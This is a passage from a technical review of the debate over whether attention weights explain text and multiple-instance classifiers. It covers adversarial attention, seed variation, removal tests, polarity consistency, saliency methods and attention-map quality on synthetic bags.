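Jain and Wallace call the weights they found *adversarial attention*. For many texts the JSD was close to its maximum. Alternatives were only slightly harder to find for texts with one very large weight. By the counting argument in the last section, alternative weights must exist for almost any long text, and the search shows that in trained recurrent networks they can be about as different from the original weights as possible. Jain and Wallace report that the encoder that processes each word alone did better in these tests as well.

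The Diabetes dataset was an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, the search found only weights similar to the originals, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights gave about the same prediction. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words are strong signs of the disease, so moving weight away from them changes the prediction sharply. A summary of a patient without diabetes has no such words, so any weights give about the same prediction.

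Positive and negative bags differ in the same way under the standard assumption of multiple instance learning. If a slide network behaves like the Diabetes network, its heatmap for a slide with one small tumour may be more trustworthy than its heatmap for a healthy slide.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the shuffled and adversarial weights. An earlier version of their argument had appeared as a blog post, and Jain and Wallace revised their paper after the discussion that followed, so each paper takes some account of the other.

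Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objection is that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because the layer that computes them was trained together with it. Jain and Wallace disconnected this layer and inserted adversarial weights for each text separately, so there may be no trained network that would produce all of those weights. Jain and Wallace had conceded part of this, noting that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer itself.

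The search was also free to adjust 179 weights in an average IMDB review, so Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that it succeeded. "Attention is not Explanation" also did not report how much weights vary between ordinary training runs, which readers need to know to judge whether a difference is large.

The reply proposed four tests of its own, limited to recurrent networks and six of the two-class datasets. A poster by Wiegreffe (2019) gives three conditions for attention to count as a faithful explanation. Good performance should depend on attention, other trained networks should not reach similar predictions with different weights, and the weights should also work in a network that processes words without context.

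### Equal weights as a baseline

The simplest test trains the network with equal weights in place of attention. If the network does about as well, the task does not require attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that it performed almost as well on the two news datasets, concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped both datasets from their later tests. One of them is 20 Newsgroups, which gave the lowest correlations in "Attention is not Explanation", so those correlations come from a task on which attention adds almost nothing.

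However, a network can rely on attention even when another network could manage without it. Tutek and Šnajder took networks trained with attention and set their attention weights equal. The table compares the drop in F1 points in the two experiments.

| Dataset | Trained with equal weights | Trained with attention, then set to equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.8 | 9.8 |
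| SST | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| IMDB | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Anemia | 3.9 | 21.6 |

The networks differ slightly in size, but the pattern is the same on every dataset. On Diabetes, training with equal attention weights lowered F1 by 6.9 points, whereas any change to the attention weights of a trained network lowered it to 0. The equal-weights baseline is therefore useful for choosing tasks on which attention is worth studying, but not for determining whether a particular trained network uses its attention weights.

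### Variation between training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter next trained eight networks that differed only in their *random seed*, which sets the starting values of the parameters. On SST, the attention weights were similar across networks, so ordinary variation between seeds cannot account for a very different heatmap on that dataset. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely. The adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients are less impressive because retraining with a different seed can produce similar ones.

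The seed test weakens the adversarial weights as evidence, but it does not make the Diabetes heatmaps any more useful. If the heatmap for a negative Diabetes summary depends largely on the random seed, a doctor who looks at it learns little about the patient or about why networks of this type give that answer.

### Weights as a guide for a simpler network

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter put the attention weights from a trained recurrent network into a simpler network. The simpler network processes each word separately and must use the weights it is given to pool the word embeddings. If informative words have higher weights, the network should do better with these weights than with equal ones. The table gives its F1 scores. The last row uses weights from the trained adversary described below.

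| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the recurrent network's weights worked better than the weights the simple network learned for itself, though the difference on SST was under one point. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the recurrent network's weights are not arbitrary and that they measure word importance in a way that is useful beyond the network that produced them.

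That is good evidence that the weights are informative, but informative weights are not necessarily faithful. The recurrent network processes the whole text before the attention layer assigns any weights. Suppose a review calls the acting "brilliant" and the film "dull", and the recurrent network classifies it as negative because of the structure of the sentence. If the attention layer then gives a large weight to "dull", the simple network will also classify the review as negative. The weights contain information about the recurrent network's prediction, even though the network did not base that prediction on the word "dull".

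### A whole network trained to attend elsewhere

The last test repairs the flaw that Wiegreffe and Pinter saw in the first paper's search. Instead of choosing new weights for each text, they trained a complete second network to match the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. For each text, the second network $a$ and the original $b$ contribute

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

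to the quantity that training minimises. $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are the two sets of attention weights, and KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is another measure of how far apart they are. A larger $\lambda$ puts more pressure on the attention to differ.

With $\lambda = 0$, the second network only had to copy predictions, and its attention ended up close to the original's, with a JSD between 0.04 and 0.10. With larger $\lambda$, its attention moved much further from the original's. The table shows two such networks for each dataset. The moderate adversary has the best F1 among the networks with a mean JSD of at least 0.4. The strong adversary was trained with $\lambda = 0.001$, and Wiegreffe and Pinter used its attention weights as a guide in the test above.

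| Dataset | Original F1 | Moderate adversary: JSD | F1 | Strong adversary: JSD | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.775 | 0.646 | 0.690 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.481 | 0.942 | 0.576 | 0.938 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.514 | 0.823 | 0.623 | 0.815 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.405 | 0.906 | 0.615 | 0.905 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that Jain and Wallace's search, which chose weights separately for each text, could move attention considerably further from the original than whole networks could for the same change in predictions. In one positive review, the search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary spread sizeable weights over several words. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore call the earlier result "a considerable exaggeration", but they also say their own curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

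The results seem to support Jain and Wallace more than the tone of the reply suggests. The strong IMDB adversary's attention is almost as far from the original's as possible, yet it classifies reviews just as well. Its predictions differ from the original's by 0.022 on average, compared with 0.011 for a network that only had to copy them. Diabetes is again the exception, because the strong adversary loses 8.5 points of F1 there.

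The guide test has two readings for the same reason. The IMDB adversary's weights gave the simple network an F1 of 0.700, well below the 0.863 it reached with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that normal training finds something meaningful that an adversary loses. But the adversary itself reached 0.905 while attending to words that are a poor guide on their own, presumably because its contextual embeddings carry information from the rest of the review. A recurrent network can therefore be accurate and still have a misleading heatmap. Normal training does not seem to produce such a network, but it is possible to train one deliberately.

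Tutek and Šnajder tried the same kind of training but chose to draw few conclusions from it. A network that has to copy another's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which may push it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. We also cannot tell whether a very different heatmap is misleading or just another good explanation unless we know which words are good reasons for a label.

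The reply rebuts one argument, which relies on weights chosen separately for each text. The network's attention layer might never produce those weights, so they do not prove that its own weights are unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations, and their reply confirms that accurate networks with very different heatmaps exist for some tasks. A second network with a different heatmap does not prove that the first one's heatmap is unfaithful either, since two networks may reach the same answer in different ways.

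### Whether an explanation has to be unique

The experiments reflect a disagreement about what an explanation is. Jain and Wallace hold that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction, so if both heatmaps are compatible with the prediction, neither explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", and that finding a second explanation does not make the first false.

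Each side concedes part of the other's argument. Jain and Wallace allow that one prediction may have several good explanations, and that in some settings it may be enough to show a sufficient reason, though they would still prefer the model to highlight every reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that an explanation need not be unique if it only has to be plausible, in which case people should judge it. If it has to show how a model's inputs lead to its output, they consider the demand for uniqueness well defined, so they built a stricter adversary instead of dismissing the demand.

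Whether alternative weights undermine an explanation depends on why they preserve the prediction. Suppose a review contains both "awful" and "boring", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. Weights on one word or the other then give two partial explanations that are both true, and Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that neither refutes the other. Moving the weight from "waste" to "was" is different, because "was" expresses no opinion of the film. The prediction can stay the same only if the embedding at "was" already contains sentiment from elsewhere in the text. The heatmap then correctly shows which vector the network used but misleads a reader who takes it to be about the word. The search counts both cases as successes, so a high JSD does not distinguish them.

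### Later judgements

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveys the work that built on the two papers. It found that researchers from different areas contributed without citing each other, often with experiments on only one or two tasks of their choice. The survey does not side with either paper, and it describes how to measure faithfulness as a question that is still open.

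Neely and colleagues (2021) challenged the one test that both sides had accepted, which was agreement with other explanation methods. They compared attention with five other methods and found only slight agreement among all of them. They concluded that agreement with another method should not be a criterion for judging an explanation. If they are right, a low tau between attention and gradients shows that the two measure different things, but not which of them is wrong. The argument is weaker against leave-one-out, which directly measures how a deletion changes the output.

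Other studies support the reply. Ju and colleagues (2021) argued that a network with replaced weights no longer counts as a trained model, so its behaviour means little. Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argued on philosophical grounds that we cannot isolate an attention layer's link to the output from the rest of the network, so weights alone cannot be a causal explanation. On that view, experiments like those of 2019 were bound to fail, whichever side ran them.

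The task may also matter. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) found that attention over a single text works like a simple gate and does not explain the prediction, whereas in translation or in comparing two sentences, changing the weights seriously harms performance. The results in "Attention is not Explanation" fit this only partly. Shuffling the weights did disturb the answers on CNN, as Wiegreffe and Pinter point out, but CNN and bAbI also had some of the lowest correlations in that paper.

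Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, repeated the comparison on nearly the same datasets with a different measure. They put the most attended embedding from every text in one group, the second most attended in another, and so on. For each group they estimated the *mutual information* between the embeddings and the network's output, which is how much the embeddings reveal about the output. If attention finds the most informative embeddings, mutual information should be highest in the first group and fall with each later one.

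For a BiLSTM with the attention formula used above, the two orders agreed with an average tau of 0.92. This version of tau penalises disagreements among the largest weights most. Across all the encoders tested, the average was 0.80 for that formula but 0.45 for attention scores computed by a simple product. Weights were also less reliable when they were nearly equal. When Wen and colleagues trained adversaries using the reply's method, tau fell by no more than 0.09.

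The result is closer to Jain and Wallace's than 0.92 and 0.37 suggest. It describes averages over a whole test set, whereas the earlier figures compare words within one text. It also concerns embeddings instead of words, a limit that Wen and colleagues state. For example, their AG News adversary attended to almost entirely different words from the original network, with a JSD of 0.66 between their attention distributions. Yet both networks were 96% accurate, and both gave their largest weights to their most informative embeddings, so each heatmap correctly showed where information was in its own network.

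### The exchange in recent papers

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite the exchange, sometimes for more than it established. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes the first paper as having found "a systemic failure" on both agreement and uniqueness, which is too sweeping given the results for the simple encoder and for Diabetes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats the alternative weights as evidence that several attention patterns can implement the same computation, but the experiments showed only that they can produce the same output. That paper's more cautious conclusion, that raw weights are not enough to establish causal importance, is easier to defend.

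*Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons* (2025), a physics paper, reports a consensus that attention maps provide at least "an" explanation of a model's inner workings, which is more than Wiegreffe and Pinter claimed. A summary of their work in AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) warns against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and encourages researchers to test each task and model separately. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) uses one of those tests as a rule of thumb: if a network does not need its attention layer, that layer is unlikely to explain anything.

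Most of this evidence also comes from an older type of model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the studies dealt largely with classifiers, and examines the same question in language models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2. Its experiments shift 16–24% of the attention and test whether the model's behaviour changes in the predicted direction, which is stricter than testing whether the output changes at all.

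*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) presents a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case and assigns attention weights to the sentences of the case. The paper adopts the reply's view that these weights are one explanation among several possible ones, but it also removes the most attended sentences and checks whether the predictions change.

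## Removing the attended words: order and direction of effect

To test a heatmap, removing the most attended items and checking the prediction is more direct than searching for a second heatmap. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran such removal tests independently of Jain and Wallace, at about the same time. They also used a less demanding criterion, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, not whether those vectors still represent the words at the same positions.

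### Hierarchical and flat networks

Serrano and Smith started from the *hierarchical attention network*, a 2016 design with two attention layers. The first layer pools the words of each sentence into a sentence vector. The second pools the sentence vectors into a document vector, which a linear head turns into class probabilities. They also trained flat networks, which have a single attention layer over all the words. They tested only the final attention layer, so they removed sentences in the hierarchical networks and words in the flat ones.

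Each design had one version with a recurrent encoder that reads the whole sequence, one with a convolutional encoder that mixes each item with at most two neighbours on either side, and one with no encoder. All six versions were trained on four datasets. For Yahoo Answers, the network must predict which of ten topics a question belongs to. For the other three, it must predict a review's rating, with ten possible ratings for IMDB and five for Amazon and Yelp. The average text length ranges from 4 sentences (Amazon) to 16 (IMDB).

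### Removing one item

Serrano and Smith set the largest attention weight in a text to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and ran the head again. They then did the same with a different item chosen at random. In the vast majority of texts, removing the most attended item changed the class probabilities more than removing the random one. Most exceptions were texts in which the two weights were nearly equal. But the two effects were often almost the same size, even when the weights differed by 0.4.

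They also recorded *decision flips*, in which the most probable class changed. The table gives the percentage of test texts with each outcome for the hierarchical network with a recurrent encoder.

| Dataset | Both removals flip the decision | Only the most attended item does | Only the random item does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 0.5 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 2.2 | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
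| Amazon | 2.7 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

Serrano and Smith arrange these figures in a two-by-two grid for each dataset. The middle two columns here are the off-diagonal cells, the only ones that show a difference between the two items. If attention identifies the more important item, "only the most attended" should be large and "only the random item" close to zero. On IMDB the figures are 12.2 and 1.4, so when exactly one of the two removals flipped the decision, it was the removal of the most attended sentence 90% of the time. On Amazon it was 74%.

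Serrano and Smith were more surprised by how rarely a removal changed the decision. Removing the most attended sentence left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts, although most of these texts have few sentences. They suggest that several sentences may each be enough for the right answer, as when a question about sport mentions the sport more than once. Another possible reason, based on the deletion formula, is that removing a heavily weighted item has little effect if its value is close to the average for the text.

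### Removing items until the decision changes

To deal with redundancy, Serrano and Smith removed items one after another from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few removals. The ideal benchmark is the smallest set of items that flips the decision, but a text has too many possible sets to try, so they compared attention with a random order and two others. The *gradient* order ranks items by how much the predicted class's probability would rise if the item's attention weight increased slightly. The *product* order multiplies that gradient by the weight. For a linear head with one output, these two quantities are the value $v_k$ and the contribution $a_k v_k$ from the worked calculation.

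Removing items in order of attention weight often flipped the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but clearly later than the other two orders did. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these networks, the gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of all texts. No order reliably flipped the decision after only a few removals, and for some networks and orders, at least half the texts needed almost every item removed.

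Flat networks that mix only neighbouring words changed their decisions after far fewer removals than recurrent ones, and networks without an encoder needed even fewer. In those networks, ordering the removals by attention worked about as well as ordering them by gradient, or better, though ordering by the product of the two was often best. Serrano and Smith conclude that a recurrent encoder spreads the evidence from a few words over many vectors.

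The same pattern appears when only the top item of each ranking is removed. The percentages below are the share of texts in which that one removal flips the decision, averaged from Serrano and Smith's figures for the four datasets.

| Network | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, recurrent encoder | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Hierarchical, neighbours only | 14 | 18 | 21 |
| Hierarchical, no encoder | 32 | 37 | 43 |
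| Flat, recurrent encoder | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Flat, neighbours only | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Flat, no encoder | 19 | 11 | 32 |

The product beats attention in all 24 networks, but the gradient alone does not. According to the paper's appendix, the gradient does worse than attention in 14 of the 24, but the appendix's tables show 10.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, ran a similar test on five other datasets. They deleted words from the text before it reached the encoder, so their results apply to words and not just vectors. The table gives the average percentage of words they had to delete before an ordinary attention network's decision changed.

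| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59 | 52 | 52 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 56 | 44 | 44 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 57 | 46 | 43 |
| Convolutional | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| Each word alone | 41 | 21 | 17 |

Attention again does best when the encoder mixes words least, but here the gradient does better even when the encoder handles each word alone. Even with the better rankings, the list of words to delete can be too long to help a reader. In hospital summaries averaging about 2,200 words, about 220 still had to be deleted when following the product order.

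### What Serrano and Smith concluded

"Is Attention Interpretable?" says in its abstract that attention "noisily predicts input components' overall importance to a model" but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". In its conclusion, the paper acknowledges that the highest weight often has more impact than a lower one, that weights seem more helpful without contextual encoding, and that attention "may yet be interpretable in other ways". But it ends by saying of attention that "as an importance ranking, it fails to explain model decisions". That verdict is fair for the recurrent networks but harsh for the networks without an encoder, where attention matched the gradient order.

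The test also has a built-in disadvantage for attention. Take an invented text of four sentences, where a positive output means a favourable review.

| Sentence | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.35 | 2 |
| C | 0.15 | −1 |
| D | 0.10 | −1 |

The output is 0.25, so the decision is "favourable". The attention order removes A first, which raises the output to 0.75, and the decision flips only when B is removed too. The gradient and product orders remove B first, which lowers the output to −0.69 and flips the decision immediately. A matters to the output, but it counts against the decision, so removing it first delays the flip. Serrano and Smith acknowledge this limitation. One could instead test whether the largest weights fall on the items that push hardest towards any class.

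### Support or opposition

Attention weights have no sign, yet readers of a heatmap usually assume that a highlighted item supports the prediction. Liu and colleagues designed a 2022 test of this assumption. An explanation has *polarity consistency* if items that raise the model's confidence in its prediction have positive weights and items that lower it have negative weights.

Their *faithfulness violation test* takes the item $x^*$ whose weight is largest in absolute value, removes it and calculates

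$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y},$$

where $f(\cdot)_{\hat y}$ is the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. If the weight is positive and $\Delta C$ is negative, or the reverse, the explanation violates polarity consistency. For raw attention weights, a violation means that the model becomes more confident without its most attended item. Sentence A is an example.

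Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, covering six tasks from rating reviews to answering questions about images. The table gives the percentage of violations for most methods. *Integrated gradients* and *input times gradient* assign importance directly to the input, as explained below.

| Method | Recurrent, convolutional and similar networks | Transformers |
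|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Attention weight | 30.9 | 45.4 |
| Attention weight times vector length | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Attention weight times gradient | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Input times gradient | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention times gradient, combined over all layers | – | 21.2 |

In the simpler networks, the most attended item counted against the prediction in almost a third of cases. In the transformers, attention did barely better than random weights. The two columns are not directly comparable, because the transformers were tested only on questions about images. On that task, raw attention also had a violation rate of about 40% in one of the simpler networks.

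Multiplying attention by the gradient helps through both the gradient's sign and its size, which Liu and colleagues tested separately. On Yelp reviews, the violation rate was 31% for raw attention, 16% with only the gradient's sign, 15% with only its size, and 2% with the full gradient. On AG News, the corresponding rates were 28%, 18%, 7% and 3%. They take these results as evidence that an explanation needs to identify direction. But weights multiplied by only the gradient's size are never negative, so they can't show direction, and they still did at least as well as weights multiplied by only its sign. Adding a sign leaves the same item at the top, whereas multiplying by the size can put a different item there. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from choosing a better item, and not only from identifying its direction of effect.

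### States the model never met in training

All these tests depend on what happens after words are removed, but the removal itself may confuse the model. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, describe this as a known problem with erasing parts of an input. The altered text may be *out of distribution*, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and the model's confidence may drop for that reason rather than because an important word is missing. A review missing half its words hardly resembles a normal review, and in these experiments the networks often lost more than half before they changed their decision.

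Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights partly to reduce this problem. Removing items without rescaling would shrink the document vector towards zero in a way that never happens in training. Rescaling keeps it a weighted average of vectors the network computed from a real text, though the average may be unusual, especially if only a few low-weight items remain. If the decision still had not flipped when they reached the last item, Serrano and Smith replaced the document vector with zeros, which rescaling cannot make realistic. They excluded texts whose decision did not change even then.

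Liu and colleagues removed each item in three ways and averaged the results. They cut it out of the input, set its attention weight to zero, or replaced it with a mask token (for image regions, a vector of zeros). Averaging makes the result depend less on any one method, but it does not rule out a distortion common to all three. Liu and colleagues accept that such a distortion may affect their results to some extent, but argue that these errors are unavoidable in current evaluations of explanations.

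Comparisons between rankings are safer than the absolute numbers because every ranking goes through the same kind of removal. Even so, a ranking could come out ahead because it puts first the words whose absence most disrupts the model. The objection is weakest for Serrano and Smith's single removals in hierarchical networks, where the document loses one sentence and the rest stay the same, and strongest when nearly everything has to be removed.

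### Attributing the output to the input

Bastings and Filippova think the debate overlooked an obvious alternative, *input saliency methods*. They observe that the goal in most of the papers is to find which input words mattered most for a prediction, and that the implied user is a model developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Because saliency methods exist for exactly that purpose, Bastings and Filippova see no reason to use attention instead.

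The simplest such method uses the gradient alone, which measures only the model's sensitivity to a word. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding gives input times gradient, an estimate of how much the word contributed to the prediction. Both methods can fail when a model is very confident, because at a probability of 99.9% the gradient may be close to zero even for the words responsible for the prediction.

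Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline $b$, such as a text of all-zero embeddings, and moving to the real text $x$ in $m$ equal steps. The importance of word $i$ for class $c$ is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\Big(b + \frac{k}{m}(x-b)\Big)\cdot (x_i - b_i),$$

the average gradient along the way multiplied by the total change in the word's embedding. Somewhere between the baseline and the real text the model has to make up its mind, and the average includes the gradients from that stretch. *Occlusion*, another saliency method, is close to the leave-one-out measure of Jain and Wallace.

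Bastings and Filippova mainly argue that saliency methods usually cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes only one point in the middle. They add that convenience is a poor excuse for using attention instead, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the network. They also find it odd that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

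Bastings and Filippova still consider it legitimate to study what attention does inside a network, and they think the weights may be useful to a different user. For instance, Strout and colleagues (2019) found that people finished a task faster with attention trained under supervision than with random or unsupervised attention. Bastings and Filippova also treat saliency as an incomplete answer, since some of its methods are unreliable and a list of importance values shows little about how words act together.

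The experiments support them on simple networks, where integrated gradients had 9.5% violations and raw attention had 30.9%. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's data, averaged over datasets and attention formulas, deleting the words ranked highest by integrated gradients also changed the decision with fewer deletions than using raw attention, for all five encoders. With an LSTM, this took 33% of the words, compared with 56% for raw attention.

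Saliency methods can follow the whole computation and still rank words poorly, and the strongest evidence for this comes from transformers. In the study by Liu and colleagues, input times gradient had 50.1% violations, more than raw attention and even random weights, and integrated gradients was only slightly better than attention. The method with the fewest violations combined attention weights with gradients across all layers. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's test with BERT, about 73% of the words had to be deleted when input times gradient ranked them, compared with 59% for raw attention.

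Chrysostomou and Aletras also modified their networks to scale each word's vector by a learned score that ignores context. In these networks, the product of attention and gradient beat three saliency methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the saliency methods ran on the unmodified networks, and the modification usually improved those methods too.

Bastings and Filippova are therefore right about raw weights in the networks the debate mostly concerned, but it would be a mistake to replace attention with just any gradient method. The results for transformers favour methods that use both attention and gradients, at least on questions about images. None of these experiments used a language model that generates text. As Serrano and Smith point out, decision flips would be a poor test for such a model, because there are so many possible next words that almost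 any removal might change the choice.

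## Bags whose important instances are known

Removal tests show how a network reacts when a word is missing, but not whether the word was a good reason for the label. For most texts, there is no agreed list of which words were good reasons. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, avoided this problem by building bags from instances whose importance they had set in advance. They trained thousands of attention networks on bag labels alone, then checked whether the weights could be used to identify the important instances. Most networks did reasonably well, but some that classified every bag correctly had useless weights.

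### Three rules and three kinds of data

Each instance belongs to population 0, 1 or 2, and one of three rules determines a bag's label from the populations present in it. The rules are modeled on situations in cancer research.

| Rule | A bag is positive if it contains | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | Population 1 | Cancer cells among healthy ones |
| AND | Both population 1 and population 2 | Two groups of tumour cells that help each other grow |
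| XOR | Population 1 or population 2, but not both | Two groups that weaken each other, for example by making the tumour respond better to a drug |

"At least one" is the standard assumption of multiple instance learning and uses only populations 0 and 1. AND and XOR have no accepted definition of a key instance, so Haab and colleagues counted populations 1 and 2 as important and population 0 as unimportant, because population 0 never affects the label. This is reasonable for AND but incomplete for XOR. Under XOR, a bag with population 1 is positive partly because population 2 is absent, and attention weights can't show this because they are assigned only to instances in the bag.

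They applied each rule to three kinds of data. The simplest instances are random vectors of four numbers with a standard deviation of 1, centred on (0, 0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1, 1) or (−1, 1, 1, 1) depending on the population. The second kind is MNIST images, where a 3 belongs to population 1, a 9 to population 2 (in the AND and XOR tasks) and any other digit to population 0. The third kind is real cells from breast tumours, each with measurements of 27 proteins. Luminal cells form population 0, and two clusters of basal cells, which indicate more dangerous tumours, form the other two populations.

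Every bag has 250 instances. For the "at least one" rule, the two populations are equally likely, so about 125 instances in a positive bag are important. For the other rules, population 0 has a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. Haab and colleagues report that changing these proportions made little difference except in extreme cases, such as when one population was extremely rare, as it is in a slide with one small tumour.

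The network is the plain 2018 model, with an encoder that processes each instance alone. Haab and colleagues tried many configurations, varying the learning rate and the size and number of layers, and kept the five with the best validation accuracy for each task, much as a researcher without instance labels would have to. They then trained each of the five 100 times with different random seeds, for a total of 4,500 networks across the nine tasks.

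### Scoring the weights

Haab and colleagues scored a network by how well its attention weights separate important instances from the rest in positive bags. Their measure, the *IAUC*, is the AUC of the weights when used as a classifier for this task. It is the probability that a random important instance has a larger weight than a random unimportant one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

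Suppose a bag has two 3s with weights of 0.40 and 0.15 and three other digits with weights of 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. There are six ways to pair a 3 with another digit. The 3 has the larger weight in every pair except 0.15 with 0.25, so the IAUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The measure uses only the order of the weights, so it doesn't require a cut-off for "important". However, weights can score 1 even when they are almost equal and hardly affect the pooled vector.

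An IAUC of 1 is also impossible for the Gaussian vectors, because the populations overlap. The centres of populations 0 and 1 are two standard deviations apart, so the best possible ranking of single vectors has an AUC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For AND and XOR, ranking the vectors by the sum of their last three entries would give 0.89.

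### Accurate networks with poor maps

Haab and colleagues call a configuration bad if at least 10% of its 100 networks have an IAUC below 0.65. The table also gives the rank correlation between validation accuracy and IAUC within a configuration. For the last column, they measured the spread in IAUC (highest minus lowest) among the most accurate tenth of each configuration's networks. The column gives the largest spread found in any configuration.

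| Data | Rule | Mean IAUC | Bad configurations, of 5 | Correlation with accuracy | Largest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | At least one | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Digits | At least one | 0.80 | 0 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | 2 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
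| Cells | At least one | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

All the means are above chance, but the mean for Gaussian AND is only 0.59, whereas adding three numbers would give 0.89. XOR on digits has the highest mean, even though two of its five configurations are bad.

Accuracy is little help in finding the networks with good maps, because its correlation with map quality is close to zero in seven of the nine tasks. In two of these seven, Gaussian vectors and cells with the "at least one" rule, every network had perfect validation accuracy, so Haab and colleagues entered the correlation as 0. More accurate networks tended to have clearly better maps only for Gaussian AND and XOR, and for AND the IAUC could still differ by 0.69 among the most accurate networks.

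The largest spreads mean that some maps were worse than random. An IAUC cannot exceed 1, so a spread of 0.83 means at least one network scored 0.17 or lower. That network gave most unimportant digits larger weights than the important ones, although it was among the most accurate networks with its configuration. Other poor networks weighted all but a few instances almost equally, and those few were not necessarily important. In a good network, the weights were nearly constant across unimportant instances and rose sharply for important ones further from the boundary between the two.

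### Averaging the weights of twenty networks

Since most networks had acceptable maps, Haab and colleagues averaged the weights that 20 networks gave each instance. The averages still sum to one, so they can be plotted as an ordinary heatmap. The 20 networks either shared one configuration and differed only in their random seeds, or came from several of the top configurations. The table shows the percentage of maps with an IAUC of 0.65 or less.

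| Data | Rule | Single network | 20 networks, one configuration | 20 networks, mixed configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | At least one | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Gaussian | AND | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 42.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Digits | At least one | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Digits | AND | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Digits | XOR | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cells | At least one | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
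| Cells | AND | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cells | XOR | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Averaging helps when networks make different mistakes. If a configuration tends to produce the same bad pattern with most seeds, averaging 20 networks trained with it mostly reproduces that pattern. The middle column combines results from five configurations, so it doesn't show that averaging failed badly for some of them. Mixing configurations makes it less likely that most of the 20 networks fail in the same way, though on digits with the AND rule it did slightly worse than using one configuration.

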